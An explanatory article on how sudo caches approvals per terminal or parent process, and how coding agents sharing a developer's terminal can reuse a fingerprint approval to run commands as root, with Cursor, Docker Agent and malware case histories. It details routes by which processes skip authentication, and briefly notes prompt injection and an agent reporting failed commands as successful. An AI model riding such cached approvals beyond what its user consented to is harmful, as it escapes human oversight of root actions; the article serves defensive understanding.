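# Biometric sudo and cached sudo approvals in terminals shared with coding agents

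## Sudo, terminals and coding agents: the background

Sudo is a program on Linux, macOS and other Unix-like systems that lets a permitted user run a command with the rights of another account, usually root, the administrator's account. It normally asks for the user's password first, though many laptops accept a fingerprint instead. After one successful check, it stores a record of the approval (a *ticket*, or "time stamp record" in the manuals) and for some minutes runs further commands without asking again. Coding agents, AI programs that write and run commands on a developer's machine, now often share the developer's terminals.

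A developer types `sudo systemctl restart nginx` to restart a web server and touches the fingerprint reader when sudo asks. Two minutes later, an agent working in the same terminal runs `sudo apt-get install libpq-dev`, which installs the package as root without another fingerprint prompt. The developer would probably say the touch was for the restart, but sudo's record of the approval, called a ticket, doesn't include the command. According to ManKier's *sudoers*, an online copy of the manual for sudo's rules, the ticket holds the ID of the user who authenticated, the ID of the terminal session, a start time and a time stamp.

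### Root and the setuid bit

Root is the account with user ID 0. The kernel skips most permission checks for it, so a process running as root can read or replace nearly any file on the machine, including the files that control who may become root.

Each process has several user IDs, and two of them matter for sudo. The real user ID determines who owns the process, and the kernel checks the effective user ID to decide what the process may do. A new process inherits both from its parent, as the Linux manual page *credentials(7)* explains, so an ordinary program runs with its parent's rights. Program files with the set-user-ID (*setuid*) bit are an exception. When a process executes such a file, the kernel changes its effective user ID to that of the file's owner, according to Ubuntu's manual for the system call involved. Root owns the sudo file, which has this bit set, so when a developer with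 user ID 1000 runs sudo, the resulting process has a real ID of 1000 and an effective ID of 0 (root).

So sudo has root's rights from its first instruction, before it has checked anything. The rest of its code decides whether to pass those rights on. (If something suppresses the bit, as some sandboxes do, sudo exits with an error.)

Sudo runs its checks in a fixed order. It first establishes who is calling, and Debian's *SUDO(8)* specifies that it uses the real user ID for this. The effective user ID can't identify the caller because it is already 0 for everyone by then. Sudo then looks the user up in its policy, which is the file `/etc/sudoers` by default. The rules there state who may run which commands as whom, and if several match, the last one applies. Calls need no authentication if they come from root, if the target is the caller's own account, or if a rule waives it (a *NOPASSWD rule*).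 All other calls require either a valid ticket or authentication, by default with the caller's own password, not root's.

If all this succeeds, sudo starts the command under the target's user ID and has little control over it after that. Debian warns that when the command is itself a shell, as in `sudo sh`, the policy does not apply to anything run from that shell. An agent typing into a root shell that a developer left open therefore needs no ticket.

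### PAM and its control words

On most Linux systems and on macOS, sudo leaves the comparing of passwords and fingerprints to PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules), a library that reads a list of modules for each program and runs them in order. The list for sudo is usually in the file `/etc/pam.d/sudo`. A simplified version for a Linux laptop with a fingerprint reader could look like this:

```
auth  include     sudo-extra
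auth  sufficient  pam_fprintd.so
auth  required    pam_unix.so
```

The word `auth` marks a line as part of authentication. The second word tells PAM what to do with the result, and the manual page *pam.conf(5)* gives each control word an exact meaning:

- `include` inserts all the `auth` lines of another file, here one named `sudo-extra`, at this point in the list. Administrators use it to keep local changes in a file of their own. On a Mac, pam_tid, the module for Touch ID, can come in by this route.
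- `sufficient` ends the list at once with success if the module succeeds and no earlier `required` module has failed. PAM ignores a failure and moves on to the next line.
- `required` makes the whole list fail if the module fails, though PAM still runs the remaining modules before it reports the failure.

When `sudo-extra` is empty, PAM starts with the fingerprint module. If the finger matches, authentication succeeds without a password. If it doesn't match, or the user waits too long, PAM runs `pam_unix.so`, which asks for the password, and authentication then depends on the password alone. The list therefore requires a fingerprint or a password. Changing `sufficient` to `required` on the second line would require both. Swapping the last two lines would make the password mandatory, but the fingerprint check would then add a delay without adding a second factor, because PAM ignores a failure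 of a `sufficient` module.

If an included file such as `sudo-extra` contains a `sufficient` line and that module succeeds, PAM skips the rest of the main list as well as the rest of the included file.

PAM returns one result to sudo for the whole list of modules. If authentication succeeded, sudo writes the same ticket whether the user authenticated with a fingerprint or a password.

### Terminals, sessions and parent processes

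Sudo uses the position of a process among the other processes on the machine to determine which later commands a ticket covers. The drawing below shows a terminal window in which a developer has started an agent. PID stands for process ID, and `pts/3` is the name of a terminal device.

```
terminal window
└─ zsh             PID 410   session 410   pts/3
   ├─ sudo         PID 455   session 410   pts/3         typed by the developer
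   └─ agent        PID 470   session 410   pts/3
      └─ bash      PID 481   session 481   no terminal   the agent shell
         └─ sudo   PID 482   session 481   no terminal   written by the model
```

A *parent process* is the process that created another. The parent of the developer's sudo is `zsh`, the shell in the window, and the parent of the agent's sudo is `bash`, the shell that the agent program started. A *session* is a group of processes that share a session ID, which is the PID of the process that started the session, called its leader. A child process belongs to its parent's session unless it starts a new one with the `setsid` system call, as process 481 in the drawing did just before it became `bash`.

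The *controlling terminal* is the terminal device that the kernel associates with a session. A session gets one when its leader first opens a terminal, and a terminal can be the controlling terminal of only one session. Session 481 has none yet, and it cannot share `pts/3`, which is session 410's controlling terminal. Without the `setsid` call, `bash` and its sudo would have stayed in session 410 with `pts/3` as their controlling terminal. This would be true even if the agent program had redirected all their output into a pipe to capture it, because redirection does not change which session a process belongs to.

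By default, sudo keeps one ticket for each terminal, or for each parent process if there is no terminal. According to *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, a terminal ticket stores the start time of the session leader, and a parent-process ticket stores the start time of the parent process. This prevents a later login that happens to get the same IDs from reusing an old ticket. Whether an agent inherits an approval therefore depends largely on how its program starts a shell, which few users see.

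Sudo normally reads the password from a terminal, so a missing terminal also has a more visible effect. The personal blog post *Granting Sudo or Write Access to Non-Interactive AI Agents on Linux* (cdkagaya.design.blog) describes agents working on a remote server that stop with the error "a password is required" because no keyboard is connected to the shell where sudo runs.

The device `pts/3` is a *pseudo-terminal*, a pair of linked devices made in software. The shell reads from one end, and the program that draws the window holds the other, the master end. According to *pty(7)*, the shell receives anything written to the master end as though someone had typed it. The window program writes the developer's keystrokes there, and a code editor that lets an agent use its terminal panel can write the agent's command in the same way. The resulting sudo process is a child of `zsh`, in session 410,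 on `pts/3`, so its place in the process tree doesn't distinguish it from the one the developer typed.

### What a coding agent is

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, often called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, including a shell tool that takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests the shell tool, the program runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

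The model only writes text. The program starts the process, usually in an *agent shell* like the `bash` in the drawing, and the process inherits the developer's user ID. When it calls sudo, the real user ID is 1000, as it would be if the developer had called it. The same sudoers rules apply, and sudo logs the command under the developer's name. An administrator would have to give the agent its own account before the rules could distinguish it from the developer.

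This matters more because of *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone tries to override the model's instructions by planting text in material it will read, such as a web page or source file. The attacker's commands can then run under the developer's user ID.

Most agent programs make their own check before running a command, and it is easy to confuse with sudo's. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt in Manual mode shows the command with a short description and lets the user run it once, allow commands of that form without further prompts, or refuse. The program enforces the answer, whatever the model writes. Approval gives the command no rights beyond the user's own. If the command begins with `sudo`, sudo then makes its own check and receives no information about the user's answer. Authenticating to sudo with a fingerprint doesn't change the agent program's permission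 settings.

The agent program may also check commands without involving a person. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal sessions in Claude Code have started in auto mode by default since version 2.1.283. In this mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. If the classifier allows a sudo command and a valid ticket covers it, the command runs as root without anyone having looked at it.

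### Identity, presence and consent

A check before a root command can establish who the user is (identity), that a person is at the machine now (presence), or that this person agreed to this particular command (consent). People typing their own commands rarely need to distinguish the three, because entering a command and then a password establishes all of them within a few seconds.

PAM checks the user's identity. A correct password is good evidence of identity, but weaker evidence than it seems that the user is present. Sudo can read a password from standard input, where another program may have put it, or from a helper program. Even terminal input may come from whatever program holds the master end of a pseudo-terminal. A touch on a fingerprint reader is much better evidence of presence, because a program cannot produce one by writing characters to a pseudo-terminal.

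Neither of them shows consent to a command that somebody else wrote. Sudo's password prompt can be customised with codes for the host name, the calling user, the target user and the user whose password is required, but Debian lists no code for the command. That was reasonable when users had typed the command themselves on the line above. But if an agent calls sudo in one window while a developer is busy in another, the developer sees a fingerprint request and has to work out which command it is for. In the web server example, the touch established identity, presence and consent for the restart. For the package installation that followed, the ticket showed only that this account had recently authenticated on this terminal.

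The agent program's prompt comes closer to consent because it displays the command, though it doesn't verify who pressed the key. The command's text also may not show what it will do. `sudo ./deploy.sh` runs whatever the file contains at that moment, and an agent working under the developer's account can usually edit the file. Debian advises administrators never to grant sudo rights to programs the user can modify, for much the same reason.

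People also stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone shows little. Stronger evidence comes from the company's experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding task that included one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing such prompts with its classifier, so developers on their own machines could well refuse more often. The setting less easily explains the decline within sessions, where testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% once they had answered fifty or more prompts. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls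 in a single turn.

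## How sudo remembers an approval

Sudo keeps all of a user's tickets in one file, with one ticket for each terminal or parent process from which the user has run sudo. According to Debian's *timestamp.c*, the part of sudo's source code that handles tickets, the file's name is the caller's user ID, so user 1000's tickets are in `/run/sudo/ts/1000` by default. Only root can read or write the file, so an agent running under the developer's account can't make itself a ticket. But sudo will accept an existing ticket for the agent's command if the command comes from the terminal or parent process the ticket covers and the ticket hasn't expired.

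### The steps of the decision

Suppose a developer has just restarted a web server with sudo in the terminal `pts/3`, and an agent in the same terminal calls `sudo apt-get install libpq-dev`. Todd C. Miller, sudo's maintainer, wrote most of the code that handles this call. Miller, in *check.c*, puts the main steps in this order, once sudo knows who is calling and from where:

1. Sudo checks whether the call is exempt from authentication, for example under a NOPASSWD rule. If so, it skips the ticket entirely.
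2. It opens the caller's ticket file. If the last change to the file was before the machine booted, sudo deletes the file and starts a new one.
3. It looks for a ticket that matches the caller's terminal or parent process. If there is none, it adds one and marks it as disabled. It then locks the ticket so that no other sudo process can use it.
4. It tests the ticket. The ticket must be enabled, belong to the caller's session and be younger than the timeout.
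5. If the ticket passes, sudo skips authentication. Otherwise it calls PAM, which asks for a fingerprint or password.
6. In either case, PAM can still refuse, for example because the account has expired. If it doesn't, sudo writes the current time into the ticket and runs the command.

A command exempt from authentication neither creates nor renews a ticket. An agent with a NOPASSWD rule for one command can therefore run it all day without extending a cached approval for other commands.

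Sudo first has to find out which terminal the call came from. On Linux, it reads the device number of the process's controlling terminal from `/proc/[pid]/stat`, a text file in which the kernel describes the process. Sudo's *Potential file overwrite or tty access on Linux* describes a flaw in this lookup that the maintainers have since fixed. Spaces separate the fields in that file, and sudo didn't allow for spaces in a program's name, so a user with sudo rights could make it read the wrong number.

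sudo keeps a ticket locked until authentication is complete. According to *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, this is meant for pipelines, in which two sudo processes start at once and would otherwise both ask for a password. The second process waits for the lock, then finds the valid ticket the first has just written. The same thing happens when an agent starts two separate sudo commands at once in one terminal session. The developer gets one fingerprint request, and approving it lets both commands run.

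### What a ticket contains

The table shows the ticket from the web server example, in which the developer's shell is process 410 and leads session 410.

| Field | Value in the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | terminal | A process without a terminal using a terminal's ticket |
| `ttydev` or `ppid` | device number of `pts/3` | Use from another terminal, or from another parent process if the ticket has that type |
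| `sid` | 410 | Use by a different session |
| `start_time` | when process 410 started | Use by a later login that happens to get the same terminal and session ID |
| `auth_uid` | 1000 | Authentication with one account's password counting as authentication with another's |
| `ts` | when sudo last accepted the ticket or a new authentication | Use after the timeout |
| `flags` | enabled | Use after the user has cancelled the ticket, or when nobody has authenticated yet |

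On systems with no easy way to look up when a process started, sudo has to rely on the session ID and terminal number to tell an old session from a new one.

For `ts`, sudo uses a monotonic clock if the system has one. This clock never runs backwards, so nobody can extend a ticket by setting the computer's date back. Where possible, it also keeps counting while the machine is suspended, so a ticket with a fifteen-minute timeout will expire if a laptop sleeps for twenty minutes.

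The user ID in `auth_uid` belongs to the account whose password or fingerprint sudo checked. By default, this is the caller's own account, whatever account the command runs as. Suppose a developer with user ID 1000 authenticates to run `sudo -u postgres psql`, which opens a database prompt under the limited account `postgres`. The ticket contains 1000. If an agent in the same terminal then uses sudo to run a command as root, sudo looks for a ticket with the same ID and finds this one. The approval given for `postgres` therefore also covers the root command, provided that the sudoers rules let the developer run it as root.

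An administrator can set `rootpw` to make sudo ask for root's password, or `targetpw` to make it ask for the target account's password. The ticket then contains the ID of the account whose password was entered, so with `targetpw`, authenticating as `postgres` no longer counts for root.

### Ticket types and timeouts

Two settings in the sudoers file control most of what happens next. `timestamp_type` determines what a ticket is tied to, and Miller's *sudoers(5)*, the manual for that file, defines three main values:

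- `tty` is the default and gives each terminal its own ticket. If the caller has no terminal, sudo uses a parent-process ticket instead, as it would under `ppid`.
- `ppid` gives each parent process its own ticket. Two commands typed into the same shell share it. A command in a shell script doesn't, because the script runs in a shell process of its own.
- `global` gives the user one ticket for all terminals and parent processes.

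A fourth value, `kernel`, exists only on OpenBSD, where the kernel can store the approval as an attribute of the terminal. Older configurations often contain `tty_tickets`, an on/off setting that `timestamp_type` has replaced. On corresponds to `tty` and off to `global`.

`timestamp_timeout` is the number of minutes for which a ticket stays valid after its last use. It can be a fraction, such as 2.5. The manual's default is 5 minutes, but Debian gives 15, and Ubuntu also uses 15. Both are correct for their own packages: Miller, in *sudoers_timestamp.man.in*, the template for one of the manual pages, has a placeholder where the number should be, and whoever builds the package fills it in. An online copy of the manual can therefore give the wrong default for the reader's machine. An explicit setting removes the doubt:

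```
Defaults timestamp_type=tty
Defaults timestamp_timeout=5
```

Setting `timestamp_timeout` to zero turns tickets off. Sudo then doesn't open the ticket file and authenticates the user for every command that isn't exempt. Some administrators choose this for machines with agents on them.

With a negative timeout, tickets don't expire until the machine restarts. Sudo still checks the session first, so a `tty` ticket is useless once its session has ended. A negative timeout is riskier with `global`, because one fingerprint after startup would let every process under the user's account use sudo until the next restart, unless somebody cancelled the ticket.

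### How one approval can last all day

The timeout runs from a ticket's last use, which may be much later than the last time a person authenticated. In the following timeline, the timeout is 15 minutes and the agent shares the developer's terminal session.

| Time | Event | Ticket's age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The developer calls sudo and touches the reader | no valid ticket | Sudo writes 10:00 into the ticket |
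| 10:14 | The agent calls sudo | 14 minutes | No prompt; sudo writes 10:14 |
| 10:28 | The agent calls sudo | 14 minutes | No prompt; sudo writes 10:28 |
| 10:43 | The agent calls sudo | 15 minutes | Sudo asks for authentication |

The approval would have ended at 10:15 without renewal, but the agent was still running commands as root at 10:28 because the approval had been renewed. If the agent had kept calling sudo every 14 minutes, it would have run its 34th command at 17:56, still authorized by the touch at 10:00, and the ticket would have stayed valid until 18:11.

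According to *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, sudo updates the ticket's time whenever it runs a command. The source code matches the manual, since *check.c* makes the same update whether the command used a valid ticket or needed a password. The age comparison in *timestamp.c* is strict, so a ticket that is exactly 15 minutes old has expired.

No setting in these manuals limits the total time an approval can last through renewals. Sudo also cannot work out that total from the ticket, because the ticket has only one time field and each renewal overwrites it. At 17:56, the ticket does not show whether a person authenticated one minute ago or eight hours ago.

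Shortening the timeout from 15 minutes to 5 helps only if the agent goes more than 5 minutes without calling sudo. An agent installing and configuring software may well call sudo every minute or two, and each call restarts the timeout, so the approval would last as long as the work does.

A cached approval can expire while a long command is still running, because sudo records the time before it starts the command. If a system upgrade takes twenty minutes, the approval has expired by the time it finishes, and the user has to authenticate again for the next sudo command.

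### Which processes can use the developer's ticket

With the default type, `tty`, whether the agent's command can use the developer's existing ticket depends on how the agent program starts the command. In the table, the developer has a valid ticket for `pts/3` and session 410, and the agent runs under the developer's account. The last column shows what a new approval of the agent's command would cover.

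| How the agent's sudo runs | What sudo looks for | Uses the developer's ticket? | What a new approval there covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a child process in the developer's terminal | Terminal ticket, `pts/3`, session 410 | Yes | Everything in session 410, including the developer's commands |
| In a new session without a terminal | Parent-process ticket, process 481 | No | Sudo calls with the same parent and session |
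| In a new pseudo-terminal | Terminal ticket, `pts/7`, session 502 | No | Everything in session 502 |
| From one long-lived agent shell without a terminal | Parent-process ticket, same shell each time | No | Every sudo that this shell starts directly |
| From a new shell for each command, without a terminal | Parent-process ticket, new shell each time | No | Usually only sudo calls within the same command |

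When the agent's sudo runs in the developer's session, it finds the same device number, session ID and start time as the developer's sudo did, no matter how many shells are between them. An agent program that starts a new shell for every command but leaves them all in session 410 therefore uses the developer's ticket every time.

In a new session without a terminal, sudo looks for a ticket of the parent-process type. The developer's ticket is of the terminal type, so sudo rejects it even though the user ID matches. In a new pseudo-terminal, sudo also rejects the ticket, because its device number doesn't match even though its type does.

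Separate shells keep the developer's approval from reaching the agent, but they don't make the agent ask each time. If the agent has a long-lived shell in its own pseudo-terminal and the developer approves one command there, the agent gets its own ticket, which it renews each time it uses sudo. The developer may never have run sudo there themselves and has little reason to remember that the ticket exists.

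Without a terminal, the approval covers only sudo commands that the agent's shell starts directly. If the shell runs a script that calls sudo, sudo's parent process is the script's shell, so sudo authenticates again.

The last row includes the word "usually" because of a shortcut in common shells. When bash is given a single command, it often replaces itself with that command instead of starting a child process. The parent of sudo is then the agent program, which stays the same between commands. If the program also keeps all its commands in one session, a ticket from the first command is valid for the second, even though each had its own shell.

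If the agent program starts a new session for each command instead, the manuals disagree about the result. *sudoers_timestamp(5)* says that sudo uses the session ID only for terminal tickets, which would mean that the second command needs no authentication. *sudoers(5)* says that the session ID keeps sessions apart for every type except `global`. The source code of version 1.9.17p2 matches *sudoers(5)*. Sudo finds the ticket by its parent process, but the session ID differs, so sudo requires authentication again.

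With the `global` ticket type, the agent could use the developer's ticket in all five cases, because sudo compares neither the terminal nor the session. With `ppid`, it couldn't use the ticket in any of them, because the developer's shell is not the parent of the agent's sudo.

`ppid` is therefore an improvement for developers who start an agent in the terminal where they also use sudo. However, people who run scripts containing sudo commands will have to authenticate more often, because a ticket from the shell doesn't cover the script. `ppid` also has no effect on an agent that types into the developer's own shell, as some code editors allow, because the agent's sudo commands then have the same parent process as the developer's.

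### Options for using and cancelling tickets

Several command-line options change how sudo treats tickets for a single call. *SUDO(8)* describes them, and the source code adds some detail.

- `sudo -k` cancels the ticket for the current terminal, or for the current parent process if there is no terminal. Tickets from other terminals remain valid.
- `sudo -k command` ignores any ticket for this one command, so sudo authenticates if the policy requires it. It doesn't write or renew a ticket afterwards.
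- `sudo -K` deletes the ticket file, which cancels the user's tickets everywhere. It can't be combined with a command.
- `sudo -v` renews the ticket without running a command, and authenticates first if necessary.
- `sudo -n command` runs the command only if sudo can do so without asking for anything. Otherwise it exits with an error.
- `sudo -N command` accepts a valid ticket, or authenticates if there is none, but leaves the ticket file's time unchanged.

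Neither `-k` by itself nor `-K` requires a password. Any process under the user's account can give up an approval, including the agent.

For a developer who shares a terminal session with an agent, `sudo -k systemctl restart nginx` comes closest to approving only one command. The developer authenticates for the restart, and sudo leaves no new ticket for the agent. However, this form ignores an older ticket without cancelling it, so if the developer had used plain `sudo` five minutes earlier, the agent could still use that ticket. Running `sudo -k` on its own first would cancel it.

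Running `sudo -k` in one window doesn't cancel a ticket that belongs to an agent's pseudo-terminal in another, but `sudo -K` cancels the tickets for both.

The `-n` option suits agents, because a program without a keyboard can hang at a password prompt. Sudo looks for a ticket before it considers `-n`, so the option works normally while a ticket is valid. If there is none, sudo logs an authentication failure and exits without asking PAM to authenticate, so the fingerprint reader doesn't start either. (An administrator can change this with the setting `noninteractive_auth`.)

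Using `-n` removes a warning for the developer, since an unexpected fingerprint request at least reveals that something on the machine is trying to run as root. With the flag, the command runs or fails without prompting the developer, and only the log and the agent's own output show what happened.

Debian's manual recommends `sudo -Nnv` for checking whether a ticket is valid. A developer can run it before starting an agent in the same terminal. If it succeeds, either a valid ticket exists or the user doesn't need to authenticate. Without `-N`, the command would also renew a valid ticket.

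### How tickets became tied to terminals

Originally, sudo kept one empty file per user and used its modification time as the time stamp. An approval therefore covered everything the user ran on the machine, as `global` does today. *sudoers_timestamp(5)* lists the later changes, most of which made an approval cover less.

Sudo 1.4.0 allowed a separate ticket file for each terminal, with the terminal's name in the file name. But terminal names are reused, so a user who logged out and in again could get an old terminal name and the ticket that went with it. Version 1.7.3 added details of the terminal device to prevent this, and version 1.8.6p7 added the session ID. Since version 1.8.10, sudo has kept all of a user's tickets in one file.

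In August 2017, *sudo changeset 11041:426161a2e06f* (Miller, 2017) replaced `tty_tickets` with `timestamp_type`, because some users wanted tickets tied to the parent process. In December, *sudo changeset 11131:f0964b4cf4ac* (Miller, 2017) added the start time of the session leader or parent process to the tickets, an idea from Duncan Overbruck.

These changes address reuse by a different session, often after the original user has left. A security rule for Macs, which Tenable's *Big Sur* reproduces, requires `tty_tickets` so that sudo asks for a password at least once in each new terminal window. Otherwise, a malicious person who found an unlocked computer or an abandoned login session could open a new window and use sudo without the password, as long as the owner had recently used sudo in another window.

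Separate tickets stop an intruder from using the owner's approval in a new window, but the intruder could use it in the window where the owner last ran sudo, because that ticket is still valid. Sudo treats all commands in one terminal session as coming from the same user, including those an agent runs.

### Malware and sudo tickets

Security researchers knew about the reuse of approvals before coding agents became common. MITRE ATT&CK's *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, has covered "Sudo and Sudo Caching" (T1548.003) since January 2020. It describes malware that monitors the time stamp of the user's last sudo command, then runs its own sudo commands before the timeout. If the administrator has turned `tty_tickets` off, the malware can do this from any of the user's terminals.

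The entry, last modified in May 2026, names four pieces of software:

- Proton, malware for macOS, changes the `tty_tickets` line in the sudoers file.
- Dok, also for macOS, adds a rule that lets administrators run every command without a password.
- Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that criminals also use, can run commands through sudo.
- Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, has tried to gain root access using sudo and the directory for additional sudoers rules.

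Only Proton's method directly concerns the scope of tickets. It requires root access, since an ordinary user can't edit the sudoers file, so it helps an attacker keep or widen access more than gain it. The list is good evidence that attackers tamper with sudo's configuration, but weaker evidence that they often wait for a valid ticket. A program that merely used a valid ticket would leave an ordinary line in sudo's log under the user's own name, so such cases may be hard to notice.

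The description of the files is somewhat dated. It places the time stamps in `/var/db/sudo`, but current versions of sudo use `/run/sudo/ts` by default and make that directory accessible only to root, so an ordinary program can no longer watch the files there.

MITRE ATT&CK recommends keeping `tty_tickets` on, setting the timeout to 0 and requiring a password in every sudoers rule. Keeping `tty_tickets` on doesn't help against a program in the same terminal session as the user. Such programs include many agents and the installation scripts of software packages, which usually run as child processes of the command the developer typed. A zero timeout does help against them, because sudo keeps no approval for them to use.

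### sudo-rs

Ubuntu now ships sudo-rs, an implementation of sudo in Rust. Like the original, sudo-rs remembers authentication for a limited time and per terminal, so an agent in the developer's terminal session raises the same problem. Its developers have added the original program's settings gradually, so a line such as `timestamp_type=ppid` may not work in both. The manual page on the machine describes the installed version.

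Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64517* (2025) describes a flaw in how sudo-rs recorded tickets and rates it medium severity, at 4.4 out of 10. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.5 up to, but not including, 0.2.10, and only on machines with `targetpw` or `rootpw` enabled. On those machines, the ticket should contain the ID of the account whose password the user entered, but sudo-rs recorded the ID of the user who ran it.

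Suppose an administrator has enabled `targetpw`, and a developer with user ID 1000 may run commands as `deploy` or root but knows only the password for `deploy`. When the developer enters that password to run a command as `deploy`, the ticket should contain the ID of `deploy`, so that a later command for root would require root's password. With the flaw, the ticket contained the developer's ID, 1000, so any later sudo call from the same terminal could use it while it was valid, including a call for root.

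MITRE's *CVE-2025-64517* (2025) points out that exploiting this required an already privileged user who knew at least one of the passwords and had permission to run commands as the other accounts. Versions before 0.2.5 were safe because they didn't offer the two settings, and version 0.2.10 fixed the flaw. An agent sharing the developer's terminal would not have needed a password, because the developer had already created the ticket by authenticating as `deploy`.

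## Agents that run commands in their own shells: Cursor and the command-line agents

In September 2025, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, changed how the agent runs commands. Before the change, users could type their password into the agent's terminal when sudo asked for it, and the resulting ticket also covered the agent's next commands there. Afterwards, sudo usually had no terminal to ask in, so it failed. (The editor has a new name, Grok Build, which now appears in a banner above release notes such as Cursor's *Canvases*.)

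Much of this history comes from Cursor's support forum, where people post when something has broken. The threads are good evidence that a failure occurred in a particular version, but they can't show how common it was.

### Version 1.6 and the read-only terminal

Cursor 1.3 let the agent use the user's own terminal. AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls* dates the release to July 2025. According to Cursor's *Slash commands, summarization and improved Agent terminal*, the editor opened a new terminal in the background if there wasn't one already. The user could bring it to the front, watch the agent's commands and take over.

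In *Agent is unable to use sudo due to no TTY*, a user of version 1.7.17 recalled using this earlier kind of terminal to enter the password, "which it would cache for a while". Sudo, not Cursor, cached the approval as a ticket for the terminal, which the agent's later commands could use.

Version 1.6 gave the agent a different terminal. Cursor presented this as a fix for commands that hung or didn't exit properly at the end of a task, and didn't mention sudo. Users could read the new terminal's output but couldn't type into it. In *Agents terminals are read only*, one user reported that every sudo command failed in version 1.6.23, built on 15 September 2025. Others could no longer stop web servers that the agent had started.

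One user in *Cursor v1.6*, the discussion thread for the release, found the new terminal "much more STABLE", but a later post reported that commands still stalled several times a day. Another user complained that the agent treated failed commands as successful.

Users disagreed somewhat about when sudo stopped working. The user of 1.7.17 thought the problem went back to at least 1.5, but several others named 1.5 as the last version that worked, which fits the release notes better. Some went back to 1.5 and shared settings that turn off automatic updates. Downgrading restored the password prompt but left them without later security fixes.

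### The missing-terminal error

Users saw the error "sudo: a terminal is required to read the password", followed by a suggestion to use either the `-S` option or an askpass helper. A second line read "sudo: a password is required".

Sudo asks for a password only if the rules require authentication and it finds no valid ticket. To ask, it tries to open the controlling terminal, but the agent's process doesn't have one. Authenticating in another window won't help, because that window's ticket doesn't cover the agent's process.

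Both suggestions are other ways to get a password to sudo. With `-S`, sudo reads the password from standard input, so another program must have it and write it there. An askpass helper is a separate program that asks the user for the password, usually in a small window, and passes it to sudo. According to Debian's documentation, the helper can be set in the environment variable `SUDO_ASKPASS` or the file `sudo.conf`. If no helper is set in either place, sudo exits with an error.

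The error is older than coding agents. Atlassian's *SSH command fails if it contains sudo* describes it in Bamboo, a server that builds and deploys software, and also attributes it to the system not allocating a terminal for the command.

### Legacy terminals, arrows and NOPASSWD rules

In October 2025, a user reported the error in version 1.7.39 in the thread *Regression*. Someone replied with a setting to restore the password prompt in the agent's terminal. Two users said it worked, but a third said it didn't solve the problem. The setting, called "Legacy Terminal Tool" in other threads, brings back the older interactive terminal. It also brings back the ticket, which the agent can keep using after the user types the password once.

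The setting didn't work for everyone. In *Can not provide sudo password to agent*, a user of version 2.0.34 found instead that a small arrow above the agent's command opened a full terminal they could type in, and preferred this to the old design. Nobody in the thread established whether the agent's next command would run in the same terminal, which would determine whether a sudo ticket from the first command still applied.

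In November, *Sudo not working* reported a different error in version 2.0.77, "unable to read password: Input/output error". Sudo had apparently found something to read from, but the read failed. The agent's commands may therefore have had a terminal again by then, but one that couldn't pass on what the user typed. Cursor's staff suggested the legacy setting first, then the arrow.

In December, a Cursor user called vibe-qa (2025) reported that sudo commands were impossible to run in version 2.2.8. Dean Rie of Cursor replied that the agent didn't support commands requiring sudo or root at the time.

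By January 2026, the workarounds were failing too. The legacy setting had no effect for the user who started the thread *Sudo not working (again!) in terminal (Cursor version 2.3.40)*. Another user, on version 2.4.21, said the agent moved on before they could click the arrow.

In *The Legacy Terminal option doesn't work anymore*, a Windows user reports that one chat in Cursor 2.3.34 got an interactive terminal and another got a read-only one, though both were in the same window with the same settings. The user also found a stored flag and suspects that it comes from Cursor's servers and overrides the local setting. Whatever the cause, if the same thing happens on Linux, a developer can't tell from the settings which chats have a terminal that can hold a sudo ticket.

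Later that winter or spring, a user of version 2.4.37 gave the agent the password in the chat, and the model refused to use it. Cursor's staff replied in *Agent won´t accept sudo pass anymore* that the refusal came from the model and was not a bug in Cursor, though they agreed that sudo was broken on Linux. They first suggested the arrow and the legacy setting. When neither worked, they called a NOPASSWD rule the only reliable workaround, gave an example for `apt` and `apt-get`, and advised keeping the rule's list of commands as short as possible.

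The legacy setting also has a cost that the early threads don't mention. In *Cursor can only access Terminal with legacy terminal tool on*, a reply about version 3.7.27 explained that the older terminal bypasses Cursor's sandbox altogether. A user who turns it on to get a password prompt may therefore also remove limits on the agent's ordinary commands. (On Linux, a report from April 2026, *Linux*, describes sudo failing for another reason, the no_new_privs flag, even in a terminal the user had opened.)

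Cursor's documentation has since changed its wording. A June 2026 copy in Tech Dev Notes' *Terminal* (2026) describes the agent as running commands "directly in your terminal". This sounds like version 1.3, but it doesn't establish whether the user can type into that terminal or whether the user's sudo ticket would be valid there.

### Asking for the password outside the terminal

Cursor also has a command-line agent, Cursor CLI, which handles sudo differently from the editor. According to Cursor's *CLI Changelog* (2026), the agent began showing a password prompt in its own interface in January 2026 when a command needs sudo. The prompt hides the password as the user types and sends it to sudo over a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Cursor says in its documentation that the model never sees the password.

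In April, Cursor added desktop notifications that appear when the agent is waiting for the user, including for sudo. In July, it fixed a bug that left later requests stuck at "Authenticating…". Each sudo request now opens a fresh prompt, which could mean either that tickets never carry over from one command to the next or only that the prompt works properly whenever sudo requires authentication.

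Docker, the container company, is more explicit about its own agent program, Docker Agent. Docker's *Shell Tool* explains that every command runs in a fresh shell with no controlling terminal. By default, a sudo command that needs a password hangs until it times out, normally after 30 seconds, and the agent then usually prints instructions for the user to follow by hand. (Cursor's users got an immediate error instead, so a missing terminal doesn't always look the same from outside.)

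With the option `sudo_askpass` turned on, Docker Agent supplies an askpass helper, which works as follows:

1. The model writes a shell command that includes `sudo`.
2. The program adds the helper's details to the environment of that shell command.
3. Sudo finds no valid ticket and starts the helper.
4. The user types the password into a masked prompt in the agent's interface.
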